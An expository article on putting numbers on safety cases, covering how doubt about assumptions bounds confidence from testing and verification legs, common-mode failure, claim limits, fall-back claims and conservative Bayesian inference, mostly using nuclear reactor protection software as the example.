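# Quantifying confidence in safety cases: doubtful assumptions, common-mode failure and limits on any single leg

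## What does it mean to put numbers on a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and more recently to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

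In the nuclear industry, the organisation that runs a site writes and owns the safety case, and a regulator assesses it. Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), replaced two of its older safety case guides with a single simpler one in June 2026. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim was for operators to use safety cases as working documents again, instead of producing them mainly for the regulator. The new guide, *Safety cases*, asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. It defines claims as assertions that the case shows to be true "with appropriate confidence", but the definition doesn't give a figure for that confidence.

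Putting numbers on a safety case is an attempt to supply that figure. People disagree about whether to try, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a cautionary example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious qualitative worries about the shuttle's O-ring seals at low temperatures, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers added only after the argument has passed a check of its logic and a deliberate search for objections.

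### One protection system, two legs

Suppose software controls a system that shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong. The operator wants to claim that the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed, is below 1 in 1,000. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works through an example of this kind with two lines of argument, or legs.

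One leg rests on testing. Engineers present the software with 4,603 demands, and it handles every one correctly. This result is the evidence for the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The leg also needs an assumption, which is a statement the leg relies on but its own evidence does not establish. Here the engineers assume that the test demands are statistically independent of each other and representative of the demands the plant will really make, and no number of successful tests can show that they are representative.

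The other leg rests on mathematical verification. Engineers prove that the program does what its formal specification requires, and this proof is the evidence that the software contains no faults at all, a stronger claim than the operator needs. This leg assumes that the formal specification correctly captures what the plant's engineers wanted.

Bloomfield and Littlewood write each leg as a triple of claim $G$, evidence $E$ and assumption. For the testing leg, $A$, and the verification leg, $B$, they get

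$$P(G_A \mid E_A, \text{ass}_A) \geq 0.99, \qquad P(G_B \mid E_B, \text{ass}_B) = 1.$$

If the testing assumption is true, 4,603 clean tests make the claim about the pfd at least 99% probable. If the specification is correct, a successful proof makes the absence of faults certain, with a probability of 1. Bloomfield and Littlewood think some doubt about the specification is unavoidable, so that 1 is much less impressive than it looks.

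The two legs still have to be joined to support the top claim, the conclusion that the whole case is meant to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby attach a sideclaim to each such step, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Here the sideclaim would be that the two legs are different enough that a mistake in one would not invalidate the other. A sideclaim can have its own evidence and supporting argument. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is logically one more premise, but they keep it separate because most of the remaining doubt often lies in conditions like this.

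### Two probabilities in one sentence

The claim "We have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000" contains two probabilities. The pfd, or probability of failure on demand, is how often the software would fail over a long run of demands. The 99% is how strongly the assessors believe that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (uncertainty in the world) and the second epistemic (uncertainty about the world). They use "confidence" to mean the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and "doubt" to mean one minus confidence, which is 1% here.

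These are easy to mix up, but they call for different precautions. An engineer who reports being "99.9% sure the shutdown system works" could mean that its pfd is 1 in 1,000, in which case the system will fail on roughly one demand in every thousand, and a long enough record would show it. Or the engineer could mean a doubt of 1 in 1,000 about the claim that the software has no faults. Then either the software never fails through a fault of its own, or the claim is wrong and the failure rate could be anything.

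*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such predictions have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster could add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process and is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast is itself a probability.

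The figure of 4,603 shows how the two numbers are connected. If the pfd were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving $n$ independent demands without a failure would be $0.999^n$, which drops to 1% at $n = 4{,}603$. Software with a higher pfd would be even less likely to survive that many. This probability describes the test result, and to turn it into a degree of belief about the pfd, an assessor needs a view of the pfd from before the test. An assessor who starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence, only one fewer, but an assessor who starts out more pessimistic can need many more.

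The same clean run supports many other sentences of the same form. For a claim that the pfd is below $p$, the confidence is $1 - (1-p)^{4603}$:

| Claim: the pfd is below | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 63% |

The software is the same in every row. A developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for AI developers. A reported figure is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the exact claim, such as a failure probability, and the level of confidence in that claim.

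Each number also improves in a different way. Raising the confidence in the last row to 99% would take about 46,000 tests without a failure, according to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), but running them would not change the software's reliability. Removing a fault would lower the true pfd, even if no one had yet gathered the evidence to show it.

Official usage already combines a probability of failure with a level of confidence in it. In ONR's guide on computer-based systems, failure probabilities are conservative estimates at a confidence level of 95 to 99% unless stated otherwise. Earthquake engineers use the term "high confidence of low probability of failure". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as the strength of earthquake for which there is 95% confidence that a structure or component has less than a 5% chance of failing.

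### Inside the claim or outside it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two places where an assessor can put a probability into a safety case. In the first, which they call internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim. The top claim states a pfd, the evidence and intermediate claims also carry probabilities, and the argument cites a statistical theory to justify each step from one to the next. Some nuclear safety cases work like this. The testing leg above is internal because its claim includes the figure "below 1 in 1,000".

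External assessment leaves the claim unconditional ("the software contains no faults") and assigns the whole claim a probability that measures how strongly the assessor believes it. This approach suits the verification leg, because a proof contains no failure rate. For example, an assessor might judge it 90% likely that the specification is right. The assessor starts with judgements about the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument, then combines them step by step up to the top claim. Doing so also shows which judgements the conclusion is most sensitive to.

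The two can coexist in one case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating aleatoric uncertainty internally and epistemic uncertainty externally. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier statement of the same methodology, separates them differently in its pattern for statistical testing, where one leg covers the extent of the testing and the other covers whether the test procedure was sound. Barrett and colleagues report that when the goal is to argue for a particular failure probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise making that probability internal, so that the argument has to justify it explicitly.

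Barrett and colleagues add an indirect route, in which the developer shows compliance with a standard that ties levels of rigour to levels of risk, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. They found no equivalent for frontier AI, so its developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Legs and channels

The literature on confidence borrows heavily from the literature on redundant hardware, and the two sets of terms get mixed up. A channel is a protection system in the plant. A reactor might have one channel that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure, either of which can shut it down; engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system. A leg is a line of reasoning that supports a claim about how well the reactor is protected. The example above has two legs even if there is only one channel.

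Bloomfield and Littlewood compare a two-legged argument to a 1-out-of-2 system. An assessor rejects the claim if either leg counts against it, much as the system shuts down if either channel trips. The chance of accepting a false claim should be smaller with two legs than with one, just as a two-channel system should be less likely to fail than a single channel. They suggest that confidence might play the same role for an argument as reliability does for a system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an intuitive reason to expect some benefit: combining alternative arguments can reduce the set of assumptions on which confidence depends.

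The analogy is limited because adding a channel makes the plant safer, if the channel works, while adding a leg changes only what people are entitled to believe. A leg with a false assumption may also reach a true conclusion by luck, whereas a channel that does nothing when needed has failed. Legs can also undermine each other, which channels normally do not. If testing reveals a single failure of a kind that the proof was supposed to exclude, that failure refutes the claim of "no faults" and leaves only the testing leg.

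Practitioners also use the word "leg" in different ways. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe four ways of building two-legged arguments, while ONR's general guide uses "legs" for separate parts of a case, such as sound design, sound construction and sound operation. Legs of this second kind provide no redundancy, because a strong argument about design cannot make up for a missing one about operation.

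### What a list of layers leaves out

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, the use of several successive or diverse protections so that no single failure leads to harm. The IAEA's glossary treats the independent effectiveness of the levels as a necessary element of it. Common-mode failure is the failure of several channels or legs together from a shared cause, such as a design flaw that every channel inherits. (The IAEA calls the general phenomenon common-cause failure and reserves "common mode" for items that fail in the same way. For the arithmetic only the shared cause matters.)

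Arguments can suffer common-mode failure just as equipment can. If the engineers have misunderstood what the reactor's shutdown system will have to do, they may well repeat the mistake in both the test programme and the formal specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that finding one leg's assumption to be false would be a reason to trust the other leg less, because it suggests that the people involved did not understand the system well.

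A calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), a study of whether techniques for making AI systems safe share their weaknesses, shows how much correlation between failures can matter. In the example, harm occurs only if ten safeguards all fail, and each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1 in 10, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Real systems presumably fall between these extremes, but even a modest shared cause takes away most of the benefit. If a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would defeat all ten safeguards, the probability of harm is at least 1 in 1,000, however many more safeguards of the same sort the designers add. The probability assigned to such an event is the common-cause term.

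All of these cases list the same ten safeguards, so to tell them apart an assessor has to know how likely the legs or channels are to fail together. For a safety case, the assessor also has to judge how far to trust the assumptions beneath each leg, because the figure of 0.1 for a safeguard is itself a claim supported by a leg that may be wrong.

A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that an operator may claim for one leg or channel, however good the evidence looks. It guards against the risk that evidence can seem to justify an extremely small failure probability while resting on an assumption that nobody can check to the same precision. The UK's nuclear regulator applies a claim limit to computer-based safety systems.

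## How far does doubt about an assumption limit what one leg can show?

The testing leg in the reactor example gives 99% confidence that the software's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, but only if the test demands are independent of each other and representative of real ones. Nobody can be certain that this assumption holds. If the engineers drew their test demands from plant records with few sudden losses of pressure, the software could pass all 4,603 tests and still mishandle the next sudden loss. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much confidence remains when an assessor has some doubt about the assumption.

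### The doubt that more testing cannot remove

Let $a$ be the doubt that the test results leave about the claim when the assumption is true, and let $p$ be the doubt about the assumption itself. The assumption is either true or false, so the total doubt about the claim is an average over those two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(\neg G_A \mid E_A) = P(\neg G_A \mid E_A, \text{ass}_A)\,P(\text{ass}_A) + P(\neg G_A \mid E_A, \neg\text{ass}_A)\,P(\neg\text{ass}_A),$$

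where $\neg$ means "not". If the assumption is true, the doubt about the claim is at most $a$. If it is false, the tests no longer support any particular figure, so Bloomfield and Littlewood take the worst case and treat the claim as certainly false. That gives

$$P(\neg G_A \mid E_A) \leq a(1-p) + p.$$

With 4,603 clean tests, $a$ is 1%. If the assessor also has a 1% doubt that the tests were representative, the bound on doubt about the claim nearly doubles, from 1% to $0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199$, or about 2%.

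Running more tests reduces $a$ but leaves $p$ where it was:

| Clean tests | Doubt if the assumption is true ($a$) | Bound when $p$ = 1% | Bound when $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 4,603 | 1% | 1.99% | 10.9% |
| 9,206 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.01% |
| No limit | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Doubling the test programme from 4,603 to 9,206 demands helps somewhat when $p$ is 1% but hardly at all when $p$ is 10%. Further tests cannot bring the bound below $p$ in either case. An engineer with time to spare would do better to compare the test demands with the plant's own records, because that comparison gives evidence about the assumption.

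For the verification leg, $a$ is zero because a proof leaves no statistical doubt. The bound is then $p$, so the proof justifies exactly as much confidence as the assessor has in the specification.

The same bound is simpler in terms of confidence. Since $1-[a(1-p)+p]=(1-a)(1-p)$, the two confidences multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby treat sideclaims this way. In one of their examples, the assessor has 80% confidence in a subclaim and 90% in the sideclaim, and applies a factor of 0.95 for the inference between them. Confidence in the parent claim is the product, 68.4%, which is lower than any of the three.

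A real leg also has more than one assumption. The testing leg needs independent demands, representative demands and a reliable way of telling whether the software passed each test. With a 1% doubt about each, $p$ could be as high as 3%.

Strictly, $p$ should be the doubt about the assumption after the tests, but Bloomfield and Littlewood use one figure throughout. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% doubt, expects representative tests to produce a clean run half the time, and expects unrepresentative tests to be so easy that a clean run is certain. After a clean run, the doubt about the assumption should rise to about 2%, because the result is weak evidence that the tests were too easy.

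### From doubt to a failure probability

Analysts who calculate the risk of a whole plant want a single failure probability for each protection system. They can't easily use a pair of numbers such as "1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence".

The problem came up in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British reactor with a software-based protection system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. A review of the plant's wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, it was cautious enough to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value.

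Bishop and colleagues test that reasoning. Their expert will commit to only one statement, that the pfd is below $y$ with confidence $1-x$. Many different sets of beliefs fit this statement. In the most pessimistic set, the pfd is exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and it is 1 if the claim is false, so the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of these:

$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

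For a claim of 1 in 1,000 held with 99% confidence, $x$ is 0.01 and $y$ is 0.001. The bound is then 0.01099, or about 1.1 in 100, about eleven times the claimed figure. The doubt contributes ten times as much to the bound as the claim, so strengthening the claim to 1 in a million while keeping the 1% doubt would still leave the bound at about 1 in 100.

The Sizewell reasoning can justify treating 1 in 1,000 as the true pfd, but only if the expert is at least 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

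This formula has the same algebraic form as Bloomfield and Littlewood's testing-leg bound, but it gives the chance that the system fails on the next demand rather than the doubt about a claim. An assessor can use the doubt from their formula as an input to this one. After 4,603 demands without a failure, the testing leg with $p$ = 1% leaves a doubt of 1.99% about a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Putting those numbers into $x+y-xy$ gives a chance of failure of about 2.1 in 100, or 1 in 48.

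Few engineers would believe that figure, and Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone. An experiment in *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007), which contains an earlier derivation of the bound, gives some idea of how conservative it is. Twelve safety experts judged a protection function, and three were very pessimistic. The other nine were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 1 in 100, and their fuller beliefs implied an average pfd of about 1 in 100. The worst-case formula, using only the statement of 90% confidence, gives 10.9 in 100.

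The experts' full beliefs gave an average failure rate about one-eleventh of the worst case, but this was still too high to support a claim much better than 1 in 100. The experts thought high failure rates unlikely, but those rates were large enough to raise the average to the edge of the range in which they had placed the system.

### Tiny risks and fallible arguments

The effect becomes extreme when the claimed probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider scientific reports that put the chance of a global catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Let $r$ be the reported figure, $u$ the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and $P(A)$ the probability that the argument is sound. The probability a reader should care about is

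$$r\,P(A) + u\,(1 - P(A)).$$

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Is 1 in 1,000 a fair guess for a flawed argument? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They split soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, with

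$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

This covers more than $p$ does in the testing leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood deliberately exclude the possibility that the expert's reasoning is faulty, and $p$ measures doubt only about the stated assumptions.

The main test case is the risk from particle colliders. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said the probability of a black-hole disaster was below $10^{-40}$. No human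 argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Doubt about an argument raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt can also lower an estimate, since a flawed argument might have overstated the risk. They also apply their reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the reported figure should stand, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

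### A chain of fall-back claims

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, bring this calculation back to engineering. Let $q_L$ be the claimed failure probability, $p_L$ the confidence in that claim, and $q_H$ the worst failure probability that the assessor thinks possible if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

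$$p_L\,q_L + (1-p_L)\,q_H.$$

Setting $q_H$ to 1 gives the earlier bound, $x+y-xy$. In the paper's example, the claimed risk is 1 in a billion with 99% confidence, and the system is sure to be no worse than 1 in 1,000. The resulting bound is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed risk but a thousand times lower than the 1 in 100 given by $q_H = 1$. Proving a smaller $q_L$ would make no practical difference unless the proof also raised confidence or ruled out some of the bad cases.

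The formula extends to a chain of confidence, in which the assessor falls back on a weaker claim whenever a stronger one turns out to be wrong. With one fall-back claim, the total risk is at most

$$p_1 q_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2 q_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,q_H.$$

Here $p_2$ is the confidence in the fall-back claim given that the main claim is false. Longer chains add a term for each extra claim.

Strigini's talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) uses new airliners as an illustration. If 90% of certified models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have one of 1 in 100, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If there is also a fall-back claim of 1 in 10,000, and we assume for illustration that it holds in 95% of the cases where the main claim fails, the risk drops to about 6 in 100,000, roughly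 seventeen times lower.

Strigini points out that safety analyses often already contain the material for such claims. This material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and the formula shows why they are right to. The 95% is the weak point, because it has to be the confidence in the fall-back that remains after the main claim has failed. An assessor who learns that certified engineers got the main claim wrong might trust the fall-back less too.

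### How harsh is the worst case?

The calculation that gave one failure every 48 demands from 4,603 clean tests includes two pessimistic steps. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false. Bishop and colleagues then treat the system as always failing if the claim is false.

Both steps are legitimate for a bound, which only has to be no lower than the truth. But the step from a false assumption to a false claim is bad logic as a description of what probably happens. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) identify it as the fallacy of denying the antecedent in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. "If the tests were representative, the claim is true" does not imply "if they weren't, the claim is false". Their method marks a claim as "unsupported" when a premise meant to support it is false.

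The safety argument for RHIC, for example, was unsound as written, but its conclusion was true as far as anyone can tell. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in a central part of the argument. That part counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had not survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year.

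Other failures do more damage to a prediction. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

An assessor can put this difference into the formula. If $b$ is the chance that the claim is false when the assumption is false, the doubt about the claim is at most $a(1-p) + bp$. With $a$ and $p$ both at 1%, lowering $b$ from 100% to 10% reduces this bound from 1.99% to 1.09%. The lowest bound that further testing can reach drops from 1% to 0.1%.

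For the verification leg, $b$ should stay at or near 100%. If the specification misstates what the plant needs, a program that follows it exactly has a fault, so the claim of "no faults" is false. The operator's weaker claim, a pfd below 1 in 1,000, could still be true if the mistake affects only very rare demands.

For the testing leg, a lower value is easier to defend, particularly when the assessor knows how the tests might be unrepresentative. Suppose the tests could have missed at most 5% of the demands that the plant will make. Even if the software fails on all of those and has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 on the rest, its overall pfd is about 5 in 100. This is much worse than the original claim but much better than a system that always fails, and the assessor can defend it as a value for $q_H$.

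An assessor has to argue for these softer numbers, though. Ord and colleagues show how hard that can be, using the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no plausible basis for assuming a figure that low without a substantive argument. When an assessor has no idea what follows from a false assumption, only a value of 1 is certain not to be too low.

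### What a clean record adds

Operating experience can supply part of the missing argument. A system that fails on every demand would fail on the first, so a few successes rule it out as the worst case. Conservative Bayesian inference makes this correction without asking experts for more than they can honestly provide. They state one or two partial beliefs, and the analyst searches for the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those statements and the operating record.

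Bishop and colleagues worked out the mathematics in their 2011 paper. The expert again says only that the pfd is below $y$ with confidence $1-x$. After $n$ demands without a failure, the most pessimistic beliefs still involve just two values, $y$ and some higher value $z$. The probability of failure on the next demand is at most

$$\max_z \; \frac{y(1-y)^n(1-x) + z(1-z)^n x}{(1-y)^n(1-x) + (1-z)^n x}.$$

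The factors $(1-y)^n$ and $(1-z)^n$ are the chances that systems with pfds of $y$ and $z$ would have survived the $n$ demands so far. Before any demands, the worst $z$ is 1. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 2 in 100, because a much worse system would probably have failed by then and a much better one would contribute less risk.

Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The middle column below shows the resulting bound. For the last column, the expert also believes, as part of that 99%, that there is a 90% chance the software has no faults at all:

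| Demands without failure | Bound, one belief only | Bound, with 90% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

Fifty demands improve the bound in the middle column by a factor of about 18. After that it stalls, because the expert has never said that the pfd might be lower than 0.0005, so no record can take the bound below that figure. Even a weak initial belief that the software might be perfect removes this limit. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this belief easier to defend than a precise statement about very small failure rates, at least for a simple system with some formal verification.

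Progress is slower when the initial doubt is larger or the target is more ambitious. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before they can believe a bound of 1 in 10,000, according to the 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues. The bound also covers only the chance of failure on the next demand. An analyst who wants the chance of surviving the next thousand demands has to find a new worst case, because the most pessimistic beliefs for one measure may not be the most pessimistic for another.

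This reasoning gives some support to the way aviation introduces new aircraft. Catastrophic failures are supposed to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. With no other evidence, $n$ hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another $n$. With strong prior confidence that the system has no critical faults, the same record supports a prediction of roughly another $10n$. A regulator can therefore allow a few aircraft to fly for a few months, then use their record to justify the next stage.

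During the first months of operation, a cautious person should believe the risk is much higher than the figure on the certificate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case where operation proved an accepted claim wrong. They find that fall-back arguments for even modest levels of safety help in this period, when there is little operating record to use.

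Relying on the record also means assuming that past demands are representative of future ones and that someone has noticed every failure. Real operation meets the first condition better than a test programme does, provided that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but demands can accumulate very slowly. An airliner can complete 50 flights in a couple of weeks, whereas a reactor's shutdown system that faces one real demand a year would take 50 years to face as many. Engineers therefore have to simulate the demands, which brings back the doubt about whether the tests are representative.

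## How much confidence does a second leg add?

More testing cannot remove an engineer's doubt about whether the tests are representative. A second leg can help, because it may support the claim even if the tests are unrepresentative. How much it helps depends mainly on the probability that both legs' assumptions are false.

Bloomfield and Littlewood list four kinds of two-legged argument that engineers use in practice:

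- A proof that the software has no faults, or none of a certain class, alongside statistical tests that support a particular pfd. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested this combination.
- Indirect evidence about the quality of the development process, alongside direct examination of the finished system. The safety case for Sizewell B used this kind.
- An extensive main leg, alongside a much simpler one that makes up for its most serious potential weaknesses. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic software took this approach.
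- The same evidence in both legs, with separate teams of analysts who do not communicate.

Separate teams can catch each other's slips in reasoning, but misleading evidence will mislead them both. Even a whole scientific community may not be diverse enough. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study showing that, for more than a century, physicists around the world were overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates of constants such as the speed of light.

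A second leg can also help when the first has too little evidence. If an operator cannot run enough tests to reach the required confidence, static analysis (examining the code without running it) may make up some of the shortfall.

### The chance that both assumptions are false

Suppose two legs each rest on a test programme. As before, let $a$ be the doubt about the claim when a leg's assumption is true, and let $p$ be the doubt about that assumption. Let $r$ be the probability that both assumptions are false.

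With probability $1-r$, at least one assumption is true. The doubt about the claim is then at most $a$, provided that two valid legs justify at least as much confidence as one. With probability $r$, both assumptions are false, and Bloomfield and Littlewood again take the worst case and treat the claim as false. The total doubt is

$$P(\neg G \mid E_1, E_2) \leq a(1-r) + r.$$

This is the single-leg bound with $r$ in place of $p$, so the second leg helps only if $r$ is smaller than $p$. Bloomfield and Littlewood also impose a condition that the bound does not need. It would make each assumption false at least half the time, which conflicts with their value of 10% for $p$.

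With $a$ and $p$ both at 10%, one testing leg gives 81% confidence and one proof leg gives 90%. Two legs give the following:

| Chance that both assumptions are false ($r$) | Two testing legs | A proof leg and a testing leg |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% | 98.55% |
| 0% | 90% | 99% |

In the top row, the two legs' assumptions are either both true or both false, and the second testing leg adds no confidence. In the row below, when one leg's assumption is false, the other's still has a 50% chance of being true, so the second leg adds 4.5 percentage points.

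Two testing legs cannot get past 90% here because the bound counts two valid legs as no better than one. This understates the confidence if the engineers can pool their results. A doubt of 10% corresponds to 2,302 clean tests, and two such runs together would reduce the doubt to 1% if both assumptions are true. If the assumptions are independent, the confidence then rises from 89.1% to 96.4%. An assessor would get the same figure by multiplying the two legs' separate doubts of 19%. Under the most optimistic assumption, that two valid legs make the claim certain, the confidence is 97.2%.

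The right-hand column is higher because a correct specification makes the claim true whatever the tests were like. The claim can be false only if the specification is wrong, and even then the testing leg may still support it. With $p_B$ as the doubt about the specification, the bound is

$$P(\neg G \mid E_A, E_B) \leq a(p_B - r) + r.$$

With independent assumptions, this is $0.1 \times 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019$, or 98.1% confidence.

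The value of $r$ matters even more when each leg is strong. Suppose that $a$ and the doubt about each assumption are all 1%. If the assumptions are independent, the proof and the tests together leave a doubt of about 0.02%. If the tests have a 50% chance of being unrepresentative when the specification is wrong, the doubt is about 0.5%, which is 25 times higher and comes almost entirely from $r$.

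All these figures also hold only if every test succeeds. A single failure refutes the proof leg's claim of no faults and, if the engineers made no mistake in the proof, shows that the specification is wrong.

A failure during testing need not defeat the testing leg, since a pfd below 1 in 1,000 allows for an occasional failure. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that 6,635 successes and one failure still give 99% confidence, though this is about 2,000 more successes than are needed when there are no failures. If the engineers repair the fault, they may be able to reuse the proof, but they need evidence that the repair worked.

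### A network for testing and verification

The bounds above treat $p$ and $r$ as fixed, but a successful proof or a clean test run also tells the assessor something about the assumptions. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, include this effect by using a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables linked by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Their network has six:

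| Variable | Depends directly on |
|---|---|
| $Z$: whether the formal specification is correct | nothing else in the model |
| $O$: whether the test oracle is correct | $Z$ |
| $S$: the software's true pfd | $Z$ |
| $V$: whether the software passes verification | $S$ and $Z$ |
| $T$: whether the tests show any failures | $S$ and $O$ |
| $C$: whether the assessor accepts the claim | $V$ and $T$ |

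Littlewood and Wright assume that the test demands are perfectly representative, so the weak point of their testing leg is the oracle, the means of judging whether the software handled each test correctly. They also assume, pessimistically, that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

They concentrate on the case where both legs succeed, since the UK nuclear industry would not accept a failure in testing whatever the statistics implied. The assessor's updated belief about the pfd is then

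$$P(S=s \mid V,T) \;\propto\; \sum_{Z} P(V \mid s,Z)\,P(s \mid Z) \sum_{O} P(T \mid s,O)\,P(O,Z).$$

If the oracle is correct, $P(T \mid s,O)$ is $(1-s)^n$, the chance that software with a pfd of $s$ survives $n$ tests. $P(O,Z)$ captures the dependence between the two assumptions. Littlewood and Wright expect this dependence to be positive, meaning that an expert who doubts the specification will also doubt the oracle.

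One of their calculations shows how much this term can matter. In it, the specification is 80% likely to be correct, verification against a correct specification is always accurate, and the software passes 4,602 tests. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, the doubt about a pfd of 1 in 1,000 is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

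Another example allows for mistakes in verification. The expert has 80% confidence in the specification and 80% in the oracle. The software has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong, and the pfd of imperfect software averages 1 in 1,000. Against a correct specification, verification rejects 10% of perfect programs and passes 10% of imperfect ones. Littlewood and Wright give the doubts in the 10% row below, and their formula supplies the other rows:

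| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 14% | 12% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

In the 10% row, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%. Multiplying the doubts from the two separate legs would have given 0.9%.

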